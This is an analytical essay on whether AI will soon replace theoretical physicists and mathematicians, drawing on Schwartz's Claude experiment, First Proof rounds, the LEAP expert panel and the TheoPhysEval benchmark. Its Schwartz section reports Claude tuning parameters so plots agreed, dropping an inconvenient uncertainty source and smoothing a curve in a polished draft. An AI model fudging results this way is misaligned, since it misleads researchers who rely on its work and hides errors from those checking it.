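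This exchange reverses the usual pattern, in which people at AI companies expect more than working scientists do. A professor with a secure university post made the bold forecast, and an employee of a leading AI company defended the human role. One pair of speakers can't overturn an average, but the exchange shows that people's forecasts don't always match what their employer would suggest. The two also disagreed less than it sounded. Schwartz told the same audience that choosing problems is the fundamental thing that people can do and AI "hasn't yet mastered", and each man separately predicted that AI might learn to ask good questions within the next decade. They agreed on what AI lacked in March 2026 and roughly on when it might acquire it, but Schwartz stressed the trend and Ginsberg stressed what was still missing.

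### Schwartz's experiment with Claude

*Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), a guest essay on the website of Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the two weeks in December 2025 that Schwartz spent guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a research problem. When electrons and positrons collide, they produce a spray of particles, and physicists describe its shape with a number called the C-parameter. Theory should predict how often each value occurs, but the usual approximations break down and give nonsense at the Sudakov shoulder, a kink in the curve of these frequencies. The task was to correct the prediction there.

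Schwartz chose a well-defined project of the sort he would give a second-year graduate student, partly because he was confident he could do it himself. He first asked all the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. He then coached Claude through a plan of 102 tasks. His rules allowed him to give written instructions, but not to edit files or paste in his own calculations.

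After three days Claude had finished 65 tasks and produced a 20-page draft that looked professional. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors that made them disagree. In a plot meant to show the prediction's uncertainty, Claude had left out one source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, and had then altered the curve to make it smoother.

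The most serious mistake was in the central formula, on which all the later results depended. Claude had carried it over unchanged from a different physical system. The formula looked natural, and even Schwartz didn't notice the problem right away. He needed hours to find the error, but once he told Claude which part to derive again, it corrected the formula and redid the calculation.

The finished paper, which took 110 drafts, contains a new theorem and predictions that experiments can test. Schwartz estimates that the work would have taken him three to five months alone, which would mean Claude made him roughly six to eleven times faster. This is one physicist's guess about a single problem. He had picked the problem because he could check every step, and a physicist without his expertise might have published the draft from day three.

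Schwartz concluded that models were already "profoundly creative" but lacked taste. He estimated that they had reached the level of a first-year graduate student in August 2025 and a second-year student in December. He expected them, "by blunt extrapolation", to reach the level of a new PhD or a postdoctoral researcher around March 2027.

### What theorists said in autumn 2026

By the autumn, leading theorists were using AI routinely. Juan Maldacena told Kagan-Kans that he uses it to search the literature and do some calculations. He said more and more physicists find it helpful with calculations "that in the past were maybe too long". Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin keeps AI agents running almost 24 hours a day. According to Huxiu, Schwartz counted his sessions during an interview in October and reached 20, each with 10 to 20 agents working on a different problem.

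These physicists were fairly calm about AI taking over calculation. Daniel Harlow of MIT thought the old way of doing physics was over or soon would be, and said he wasn't sad about it. AI had nearly completed Suvrat Raju's benchmark. He expected AI to do the calculating and people to do the thinking for at least a few months, but didn't know what would happen after that.

AI had not yet made a major discovery, but none of them would rule one out in the near future. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, said some physicists he knows estimate that physics is 6 to 12 months behind mathematics. Schwartz's predictions had become bolder since March. He now expected AI to handle most of the creative steps and write whole papers unaided by the summer of 2027, and a year later to do physics that people could no longer follow.

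Physicists were asked whether they would accept an answer to quantum gravity if it meant the end of physics done by humans. Their answers had more to do with values than with forecasts. Schwartz would accept. Maldacena thought it unimportant who creates knowledge as long as people can understand it. Harlow would refuse, and said he probably wouldn't even read the result and would go and play piano in a bar.

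### Errors that are costly to find

Hairer found that checking a model's answers took a lot of effort, and Schwartz needed hours to confirm a single mistake in Claude's work. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, another member of the First Proof team, explained part of the difficulty in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. He said the models made errors that "no human who would know what all these words mean" would make. Readers normally take fluent technical language as a sign that an author understands the subject, but they can't make that assumption with AI.

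In mathematics, proof assistants have largely resolved this objection. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* (2025), a mathematician expected to need hours to check a stranger's proof by hand. Volunteers certified the enormous proof of the Riemann hypothesis in only about a day, without having to trust Claude.

However, a proof assistant does not make a proof easier to understand. Huxiu reports that the committee that reviewed OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory relied on AI to digest the code and admitted that it did not fully understand the argument. Tao described a similar situation in July.

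The objection has weakened less in physics, where researchers have no proof assistant for most calculations. As a substitute, Schwartz had Claude, GPT and Gemini check each other's work in December 2025. They caught many errors, but in a few places all three missed the same terms. By November 2026 Claude was organizing such checks itself. It had several copies work out each step independently while finishing a black hole calculation that physicists had set out in 2003 but found too laborious to complete.

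AI also finds people's errors. Karch had written one of the faulty solutions in Raju's benchmark, and he now gives GPT-6 Astra one of his old papers every day. The model comments on almost all of them. Some of these comments may be trivial, because a model asked to find faults will nearly always produce a few.

The volume of work may now be a bigger problem than the error rate. Submissions to the main preprint server's section on high-energy theory rose about 30 percent in the first ten months of 2026, compared with the same period of 2025. In the previous 20 years, they had never grown more than 8 percent in a year. Schwartz thinks many of these papers are badly written but the science in them is probably solid, though nobody has time to read enough of them to be sure.

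### Consensus answers and new ideas

Ginsberg said in March that language models were "completely incapable" of giving an answer that departs from the consensus. By May there was a good counterexample. Mathematicians had worked for 60 years on one of Erdős's problems, starting from his own framing in terms of probability. According to Physics World, a language model took a different route and found a correct proof less than a page long.

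The AI proof that refuted Erdős's conjecture about distances is evidence against Hairer's reason for doubt, that he had seen no genuinely new idea from AI. According to The Decoder, human mathematicians adapted the proof's core technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture. They would have had little reason to borrow it if it had contained nothing new to them.

Hairer's doubts about new concepts have held up better. After OpenAI announced a batch of results in the summer, its researcher Noam Brown wrote that "we still haven't solved math" and that Astra was not building new branches of mathematics. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* quotes this remark. Brown agrees on this point with many of the sceptics at the congress.

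Mei was concerned about what AI usually does, so a few brilliant proofs don't refute the concern. A chatbot that can occasionally find an unorthodox proof may still give most users the standard answer. If thousands of physicists consult the same few models, their work could become more alike even though the models are capable of originality.

### Choosing problems

Abouzaid told the New York Times that the key step in modern research is often identifying the big motivating question and the direction from which to approach it. His colleague Lauren Williams of Harvard divided research into finding a big question, developing a framework that breaks it into smaller questions, and answering those. First Proof tested only the last of these, because it was the easiest to score.

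Physicists make the same point. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, recalls how Robert Laughlin explained the fractional quantum Hall effect, a strange behaviour of electrons in a strong magnetic field. No computer could do a direct calculation with so many interacting electrons, so Laughlin guessed a formula with the right symmetry and limiting behaviour, and later won a Nobel Prize for it. Harlow says that by the time he can start calculating, he may have done 95 percent of the work.

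Events in 2026 did little to weaken or confirm this argument. AI's famous results answer questions that people had already posed, and some support came from the impression of Raju's team that agents invent dull problems. Low scores on physics benchmarks no longer look like supporting evidence, because Sous and his colleagues at Yale had physicists regrade some of the leading benchmarks and found that evaluations were faulty and models were already close to the maximum score.

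Some people who make this argument do not expect it to remain true. Schwartz and Ginsberg both thought that AI might ask good questions within a decade, and Schwartz's autumn forecast implies that it will master most creative steps in less than a year. In 2024 Chen already expected language models to be "really, really good" at generating conjectures, because they can search many fields for connections that people now discover by chance at conferences. Generating conjectures is easier than knowing which ones matter, but an AI that produced thousands would at least give researchers something to test.

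### The need for experiments

Hilary Egan, a data scientist at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, told APS News that AI lacks the "rapid feedback loops" and large volumes of data it needs to learn from its mistakes about complex experiments. Aaronson says AI mastered mathematics and programming early because training depends on checking answers, which a computer can do in those fields. Feedback is also faster in mathematics, since an AI can attempt many proofs in the time a laboratory takes to build one apparatus.

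Feedback from experiments is scarcest in quantum gravity. Harlow points out that nobody can give him a machine-checked certificate for the correct theory, because the rules it must satisfy are unclear. A collider able to observe quantum gravity directly would need to be about a quadrillion times more powerful than the Large Hadron Collider, and with present technology its radius would be hundreds of light years. Karch says the field has plenty of ideas and that the trouble is with experiments.

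In a paper that appeared on 25 November, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works for OpenAI, proposed a new quantum theory of gravity after months of exchanges with GPT-6 Astra. Some people on social media announced that AI had discovered the theory of everything. Other physicists went through the paper and objected that it postponed the hardest steps or assumed them. They had to argue the case point by point because neither a proof assistant nor an experiment could settle whether the theory describes nature.

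Nothing AI did in 2026 removed this obstacle, and even Schwartz accepts it. He advises students who want scientific careers to consider experimental work, because no amount of computing can reveal what is inside a human cell. But human theorists can't test their theories of quantum gravity either. The lack of experiments is a good reason to expect slow progress on such questions, but a much weaker reason to expect people to stay ahead of AI on them.

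## Does the gap remain when both groups answer the same question?

In a 2025 survey, people in the AI industry and experts from other professions gave similar forecasts when they answered the same question about mathematics. The leaders of AI companies make bolder predictions than most experts, but they usually choose their own wording. The survey did not treat physicists or mathematicians as a separate group, so it only partly tests the gap between scientists and AI developers.

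### What developers have predicted

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, used to be a theoretical physicist. As a graduate student at Harvard, he worked with Nima Arkani-Hamed on scattering amplitudes, which determine the probability of each outcome of a particle collision. He left physics in 2019 because he thought AI might progress faster than almost any field of science ever had.

On 5 June 2024 Kaplan gave an online talk to an audience at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In the abstract for *Human Level AI by 2030?* (Kaplan, 2024), he said he would explain why it was "plausible" that AI would be better than humans at theoretical physics research by the end of the decade.

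Kaplan was more specific in January 2026, when he spoke to Quanta Magazine for Wolchover's *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?* He put the chance at about 50 percent that in two or three years "theoretical physicists will mostly be replaced with AI", which would write papers as good as those of Arkani-Hamed or Edward Witten, another celebrated theorist, "pretty autonomously". He therefore thought planning particle colliders ten years ahead was rather pointless, since AI would be building them by then.

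It is hard to say how much Kaplan's view changed between the two statements. The deadline moved from the end of the decade to early 2028 or early 2029, but "plausible" could mean a 20 percent chance or a 60 percent chance. He also first predicted what AI would be able to do, and later what would happen to physicists. These are separate claims, and his 50 percent estimate seems to cover both.

Other company leaders have predicted that AI will match or exceed people at nearly everything, which would include physics and mathematics. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, collect several dated examples:

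- In December 2024 Elon Musk of xAI thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. He put the chance that it would exceed all humans combined by 2030 at about 100 percent.
- In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Two months later Anthropic told the US government to expect AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners by 2027, and listed mathematics among the disciplines.
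- Also in January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term as president, which ends in January 2029.
- In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AI with all of people's cognitive abilities "maybe in the next five to 10 years", and possibly at the lower end of that range.

These leaders' forecasts differ by several years. Amodei's latest date is 2027, while Hassabis's range runs from 2030 to 2035. Most of the forecasts are also vague enough that people could dispute whether they came true. AGI has no agreed definition, and "almost all things" might or might not include proposing a theory of quantum gravity.

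They are also all executives, and their employees can be more reserved. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind and Noam Brown of OpenAI both stressed in 2026 what AI could not yet do. Comparing company leaders with university physicists therefore mixes the difference between industry and academia with the difference between executives and their employees.

### Physicists' replies to Kaplan

Cari Cesarotti, a postdoctoral fellow in CERN's theory group, told Wolchover she was sceptical of Kaplan's forecast. She notices the mistakes chatbots make and thinks physics students rely on chatbots too much. "AI is making people worse at physics," she said. In her view, the field needs people to read textbooks and think of new solutions to the hierarchy problem, the puzzle of why the Higgs boson is so much lighter than the energy scale of quantum gravity would suggest.

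Her point about mistakes is relevant to Kaplan's forecast, although it concerns the models of January 2026 and he was predicting what later models would do. Her point about students and his forecast could both be right, because if AI made students worse at physics while the models kept improving, AI would replace theorists sooner.

Adam Falkowski, a physicist in Paris quoted in the same article, was more hopeful about AI. He is very sceptical about future colliders and thinks experimental particle physics is dying, but he hopes machine learning will bring "very fast progress in the coming years" in the study of scattering amplitudes, Kaplan's old subject. He was talking about progress in theory and didn't say who would make it.

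A physics blog published a more detailed reply a few weeks later. 4gravitons' *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* takes no position on whether AI will soon write papers as good as Witten's. Instead, it supposes that Anthropic has a system whose papers physicists find as inspiring, clear and reliable as his, and asks who would lose their job. The answer depends on what "replaced" means:

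1. Universities might employ fewer theorists. But they do not have a single pot of money that they spend on whatever produces the most research. They have separate budgets for staff and equipment, they hire partly on the advice of the researchers they already have, and they want people who can win grants, which an AI cannot apply for. Politicians might use AI as a reason to cut funding, but those who already want cuts could do that long before AI reaches Witten's level.
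2. Physicists might keep their jobs and let AI do most of the work. The blog finds this more plausible, but expects it to happen unevenly. Some subfields would reward people for using AI, while others would ban it.
3. Outsiders might use AI to answer the questions that physicists had hoped to answer. Wealthy enthusiasts are already paying for attempts to build an AI physicist. They tend to fund topics they have heard of, so this too would affect some subfields much sooner than others.

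4gravitons also suggests that Kaplan's time with Arkani-Hamed gave him a distorted picture of academia. A student of someone so brilliant and charismatic may think that universities hire whoever does the best research, when physicists often disagree about which research is best.

This argument is a strong reason to put the chance of replacement by early 2029 below the chance that AI can write the papers. Academic posts can last for decades, and three years is a short time for a university to change how it hires. The argument doesn't count against Kaplan's view of the technology, so a reader could accept it and still give AI a 50 percent chance of matching Witten.

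The argument is weaker over longer periods, because it depends on universities and funding agencies carrying on much as they do now. One commenter pointed out that people were ignoring Kaplan's remark about AI building colliders. Kaplan seems to expect AI to transform the whole economy, and if he is right, how universities divide their budgets in 2026 is a poor guide to what they will do in 2036.

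### A panel that asked everyone the same question

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Panel members answer five or six questions about AI roughly once a month, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years. Experts receive about $167 for each survey, plus prizes for accuracy once the results are known. On each of the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes and the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) spent 90 minutes.

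The second survey, on AI in science, ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), it included 277 experts: 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people working in industry. The institute put the same questions to 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the American public.

One question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved by 2025. Panel members estimated the probability that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve one, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The table shows the experts' answers, as reported by Murphy and colleagues.

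| Deadline | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Boldest tenth of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% | about 45% or more |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% | about 65% or more |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% | 95% or more |

The four categories of experts gave similar answers, and so did the superforecasters and the public. For 2030, the median was 20.4 percent for experts and 20.5 percent for superforecasters. But individual experts disagreed widely. For 2040, the most doubtful tenth gave AI a 10 percent chance or less, and the most confident tenth gave it at least 95 percent. Knowing an expert's category would have helped little in guessing their forecast.

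The same was true of the panel's other questions. Murphy and colleagues took 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant faster progress, and made 408 comparisons by testing every pair of expert categories on each forecast. Only 32 (7.8 percent) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20, so a few of the differences may be real, but people in industry did not generally expect faster progress than the others did.

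Experts did differ from the public on another question about mathematics. In the first survey, the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 75 percent of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50 percent. The panel's questions can therefore detect a large gap between groups.

The only question specifically about physics was what percentage of its papers would be "AI-engaged" in 2030, meaning that their abstracts contain at least one term related to modern AI. In 2022 it was 3 percent, and the median expert expected 25 percent in 2030. This measures how much physicists use AI, or perhaps only how often they mention it. One forecaster thought theorists would leave AI out of their abstracts unless it was central to the method, and another expected its use to become so common that nobody would mention it. Someone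 who expected AI to take over physics completely could therefore have given a very low number.

### Reasons for high and low forecasts

Experts on the panel who gave high probabilities for a Millennium Prize Problem most often cited Hassabis's January 2025 statement that Google DeepMind was close to solving one. Many pointed to AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and its rising scores on FrontierMath. They also argued that mathematics suits AI because answers can be checked, and that better versions of existing language models would be enough, especially with a proof assistant and human help. One compared some of the problems to the four-colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any map), which people proved by doing the conceptual work and leaving a very long check to a computer.

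Experts who gave low probabilities thought olympiad problems were a poor guide. A mathematician on the panel noted that gifted students solve those in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium Prize Problem can take up an entire career and remain unsolved. Many doubted that language models could produce the new concepts such a problem would need, and some said AI would first need an entirely new architecture. Another expert saw little economic incentive for companies to build systems for problems so much harder than most useful work. One cited the president of the Clay Institute rather than Hassabis. The president had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious on the problems.

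These reasons are much like the ones scientists gave in interviews, but here experts within every category disagreed about them. The bolder experts also relied quite heavily on a statement by a company leader, so their forecasts aren't fully independent of what AI companies say and shouldn't count as separate confirmation of it.

Some low forecasts reflected the Clay Institute's prize rules rather than doubts about AI's ability. The institute does not award a prize until at least two years after a solution is published, and only if mathematicians generally accept it. For the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years passed between publication and award. Many of the doubtful experts thought these rules made it almost impossible for AI to meet the 2027 and 2030 deadlines, however good it became.

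Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He read the Clay Institute's rules and concluded that a solution would have to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027, so he gave success by then a 2 percent chance. For 2030 and 2040 he gave 40 and 80 percent, well above the medians. His forecast depended most on how seriously he took Hassabis, and he suspected that other panel members had given Hassabis's statement less weight.

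A quarter of the experts put the chance for 2027 at 20 percent or more. They can hardly have thought a solution was that likely to appear within four months of the survey, so they probably did not apply the two-year rule. LEAP's question doesn't include that rule. It requires "credible reports" from the Clay Institute that a solution has been found, which could come before a prize. Some experts were probably forecasting when AI would find a proof, and others when a committee would recognize it. The 10 percent median for 2027 is too low as an estimate for finding a proof and too high as an estimate for recognition.

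The experts also disagreed about what counts as help. Under LEAP's rules, a majority of five mathematicians who specialize in the solved problem's field would have to agree that AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". The bolder experts tended to use a lower standard, counting any meaningful speedup of human research. Some of the spread within each profession therefore comes from different readings of the question, although experts who argued about AI's creativity clearly disagreed about more than the wording.

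### Who was on the panel

LEAP did not treat physicists and mathematicians as a separate category. A few panel members described themselves as mathematicians, but there is no median for them. The institute recruited people whom policymakers might consult about AI, so its academic scientists were mainly computer scientists who study AI. Their expectations may be very different from those of a string theorist, for example.

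The industry category is also only a rough stand-in for the people who build frontier models. Across the first three surveys it included 76 people, and only 20 worked at one of five leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia). Another 21 worked at other prominent AI companies or had contributed to major language models.

If all 20 had put the chance for 2040 above 90 percent, and the other 56 had answered like the experts as a whole, the industry median would be roughly 75 percent instead of 60. With groups of about 60 people, a standard statistical test could easily miss a difference of that size. It would reliably detect a difference only if a randomly chosen industry member gave a higher forecast than a randomly chosen computer scientist about 65 percent of the time. LEAP's results rule out a huge gap between industry and academia, but not a moderate one, and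 employees of leading laboratories could be well above average without the results showing it.

Employees of leading laboratories were also less likely to take part, making up 18 percent of the people the institute invited but only 8 percent of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues gave these employees' answers extra weight to make up for this, and the main results hardly changed. But weighting works only if the employees who responded think like those who did not. If the most confident developers were too busy to fill in surveys, or if their employers discouraged it, giving their colleagues' answers extra weight would not make up for their absence.

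### A misreported question

The panel's first survey included a broader question that seems well suited to comparing experts with company leaders. It described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI does years of research in days or weeks, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23 percent chance of being the closest match to reality.

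Readers noticed that the survey had instead asked panel members to estimate what percentage of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030, which is a guess about other people's opinions. An expert might think rapid progress has a 10 percent chance, and expect 80 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15 percent to choose it if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share would then be about 22 percent, more than twice the probability she gives to rapid progress.

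The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism and corrected both the report and its online announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. According to the corrected report, the average expert expects 23 percent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended the design because people may still disagree in 2030 about how rapid progress has been, and it wanted a question it could score. That is a reasonable aim, but at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, so the 23 percent is weak evidence of what experts believe. The question about the Millennium Prize Problems doesn't have this flaw, because it asked for a probability directly.

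### AI researchers in 2023

In an older survey, even AI specialists were quite cautious about mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They answered in 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared. Taken together, they gave AI an even chance of being able to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals within 22 years (by about 2045), and of solving long-standing open problems, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years (by about 2050).

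Two years later, the median LEAP expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Part of the difference may come from the wording, because assisting is easier than solving a problem alone. The two surveys also recruited different people. Still, AI had improved a great deal between the surveys, and that probably raised forecasts.

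Some mathematicians expected faster progress than the AI researchers of 2023 did. In late 2024, Richard Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people at mathematical research in about ten years, roughly a decade before the date those researchers gave for publishable theorems. He had seen an extra year of progress, and he was one person speaking off the cuff. Still, knowing enough about AI to publish research on it didn't guarantee a bold forecast about mathematics.

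### Professions and company leaders

By spring 2026 the LEAP experts expected AI to have a somewhat larger effect on society than they had expected in summer 2025, but their forecasts were still far from those of the company leaders. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it would be by 2039 and a 50 percent chance that it would be by 2050. The median superforecaster's 50 percent date was 2047.

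These dates are at least 18 years later than the ones Amodei and Altman gave, and at least 12 years later than the end of Hassabis's range. Definitions account for some of that difference, though probably not all of it. The panel's AGI had to outperform a highly skilled professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, cost no more than five times as much as a person, and be on sale. Altman set no such conditions, and a leader who counted a single extraordinary internal model as AGI would choose an earlier date.

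The gap between company leaders and the typical expert is therefore much larger than any gap LEAP found between professions. On the Millennium Prize question, the gap between professions was too small to detect and is unlikely to be much more than about 15 percentage points, even if every panel member from a leading company gave an extremely bold forecast. Individuals differed far more, with 51 points separating the top and bottom quarters of forecasts for 2040.

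Some people other than company leaders seem similarly optimistic, though. A quarter of LEAP experts, who came from several professions, gave AI at least a 50 percent chance of success on a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, although that is a different event from the one Kaplan described. Matthew Schwartz, a working scientist, predicted in autumn 2026 that AI would write whole physics papers unaided by the following summer, which is earlier than Kaplan's deadline.

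The size of the gap is still unknown for physicists and mathematicians as a group. They might answer like LEAP's computer scientists, in which case the apparent gap would mostly come from comparing famous executives with ordinary academics. Or they might be more doubtful, as many of the interviews before summer 2026 suggest. The institute could find out fairly cheaply by adding a hundred randomly chosen physicists and mathematicians and a hundred researchers from the leading laboratories to its panel, then reporting the two groups' answers separately.

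## Do access to models, self-interest and self-selection explain the gap?

AI developers might expect more than working scientists because they see better models, because they profit from high expectations, or because people who already expected fast progress became developers. All three probably contribute. Early access gave developers a few months' lead in 2026, which explains many outdated judgements but not a disagreement about the next 20 years. Self-interest is a good reason to give company announcements less weight, but it doesn't show that they are false. Self-selection could produce a large gap even if nobody were biased or better informed, but no one has measured how much of the real gap it explains.

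The gap may also be smaller than headlines suggest, because people in industry and other experts gave similar forecasts when the LEAP panel asked them the same questions. The three explanations are most useful for understanding the bold public predictions of company leaders and the views of physicists and mathematicians as a group, both of which the panel left open.

### Early access

AI companies use their models internally before releasing them, so their staff can watch a new model solve problems while professors are still using the old one. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten major open problems, as Understanding AI reports. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September. Rodrigo Ochigame of Leiden University, quoted by Silicon Reckoner, said that an internal model's refutation of Erdős's distance conjecture raised "deep worries about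 closed access".

Scientists who don't pay for AI may be even further behind. Few of the young mathematicians in the MIT students' survey had the top ChatGPT subscription.

If access to models explains the gap, the gap should be widest just before a company releases a model and narrow once scientists have tried it. Scientists and developers who use the same model should also make similar forecasts.

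### First Proof

The best evidence of the developers' lead comes from First Proof, which has tested AI on unpublished mathematics three times. The paper *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the first round. Models had become so good at searching that it was hard to tell whether they had solved a problem or found someone else's solution. The team therefore wanted questions that mathematicians had come across in their own research and answered, but whose answers they had not yet posted online.

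The eleven mathematicians tried about 20 such questions on public models and kept ten. Each had a proof of roughly five pages or less, and most were lemmas from larger papers. The team published the questions on 5 February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted until releasing them on 13 February. None of the eleven worked for or advised an AI company during the project.

In the team's own tests of ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, the best attempts solved two of the ten questions. On Martin Hairer's question, ChatGPT's answer cited a short note from his website for a detailed proof that the note didn't contain. Tamara Kolda had complained to the New York Times about an AI that ignored key information in her problem, but the best answer she received was correct and needed less computation than her own. She later found its main idea in an existing paper, and she planned to use parts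 of it.

During the week before the answers came out, other people tried to do better by having several public models check each other's work. According to Scientific American, they solved only one more question. OpenAI's system appeared to solve five and Google DeepMind's Aletheia six, although experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's six. Together, the companies solved as many as eight, at least partially. The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* gives a more cautious total of at least six.

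Comparing eight with three overstates the lead of the companies' models, because the eight combines the results of two companies, neither of which solved more than six. The First Proof team also gave public models a single attempt per prompt, while the companies had a week. The companies may have used unreleased models, better software for checking answers, or undisclosed help from mathematicians. Google's team said there had been "absolutely no human intervention", but First Proof had no way to verify this. Silicon Reckoner quotes a report that several submissions in the round seemed to come from week-long dialogues that mathematicians had checked.

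Still, a mathematician with an expensive subscription had probably seen AI solve two or three of these questions, while someone at Google DeepMind had seen it solve five or six. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* concluded that "artificial intelligence is not about to replace mathematicians," which was a fair reading of the public results in February.

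Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran the second round themselves (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They accepted only public models, or software built on them, and gave each system 24 hours with no human help. The new problems had proofs of up to eight pages, and several leading models had failed to solve them in preliminary tests. Thirty mathematicians graded the answers at Harvard without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

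ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five problems. ProofCouncil, a system from a mostly academic team that has several models check and advise one another, solved six. It might have solved a seventh, but errors on OpenAI's servers stopped it from submitting an answer. Its proof for a problem about random heat flow used a new approach and gave a slightly stronger result than the human proof. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem by Larry Guth of MIT. ChatGPT invented a theorem nearly identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to one of Guth's papers.

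Some of the mathematicians who supplied problems expected more from AI than it delivered. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang of the University of Michigan gave an advanced AI system a 40 to 50 percent chance of completing the hardest step of their problem. None of the four systems produced an acceptable proof.

The third round took place in October, with proofs of up to 12 pages and negative marks for wrong answers. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems and ProofCouncil solved nine. Every problem was solved by at least one system. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the other scores as four for MerLean, an academic system, three for Anthropic's Siege, which declined to answer five questions, and zero for Humanize. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists Humanize as the only entrant built on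 an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

The table shows how many of the ten problems each kind of system solved. The public results for February combine everyone's attempts.

| Round | Public chatbot alone | Public models with added software | Company's internal system |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 2 | 3 | 5 (OpenAI), 6 (Google DeepMind) |
| June 2026 | 5 | 6 | not tested |
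| October 2026 | 7 | 9 | not tested |

By June a public chatbot was solving as many problems as OpenAI's own system had in February, even though the new problems allowed longer proofs. This suggests that OpenAI's lead over its customers was less than four months. This estimate is rough because each round had only ten problems, and the problems changed each time.

### TheoPhysEval

In physics, a benchmark by Suvrat Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli shows how quickly a careful judgement can go out of date. They asked physicists for problems from current research whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. A few contributors used unpublished results from their notes. More often, contributors changed the conditions of a calculation in one of their recent papers. The team kept problems that AI could solve because it wanted a representative collection rather than an especially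 difficult one.

In Kagan-Kans's account, Raju reported at a colloquium in September 2026 that leading models could solve about 60 percent of the problems. When the set of 50 was complete, GPT-6 Astra seemed to solve nearly 90 percent. The team then showed Astra the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Its output attributed the mistakes to the human solutions, and the physicists who had written them checked and agreed. The corrected score was 49 out of 50.

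No agent solved the remaining problem, which was to identify the equation that had produced a given curve. Its wording was a little misleading. Raju told Kagan-Kans that the benchmark would not have a second version, because it had more or less reached the limit of the well-defined calculations people can do.

Raju is an expert who had tested the models himself on unpublished problems, yet his September figure was far too low within weeks. Some of the change may have come from newer models and some from problems added since the colloquium. The last increase, from nearly 90 to 98 percent, came entirely from correcting people's mistakes. Scientists who grade AI against their own answers will underestimate it once it makes fewer errors than they do.

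The choice of model mattered as much as the date. Chandra and colleagues tested five agents in October, with and without web search.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Two physicists who tried the same problems in the same month could therefore have seen very different results, with AI solving 42 percent of them for one and 98 percent for the other. Some of the weaker agents' errors would have been obvious to an expert. On the black hole problem, Gemini and GLM used formulas for five-dimensional spacetime without adapting them to four dimensions. A physicist who saw that mistake might reasonably have concluded that AI doesn't understand the subject.

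Cost was not much of an obstacle. Astra's answers cost an average of $2.33 each with web search, compared with $0.75 for DeepSeek's, and Astra answered 22 more problems correctly. The team ran each agent only once on each version of the test, so a difference of two or three problems could be due to chance, but a difference of 22 is far too large for that.

### How much access explains

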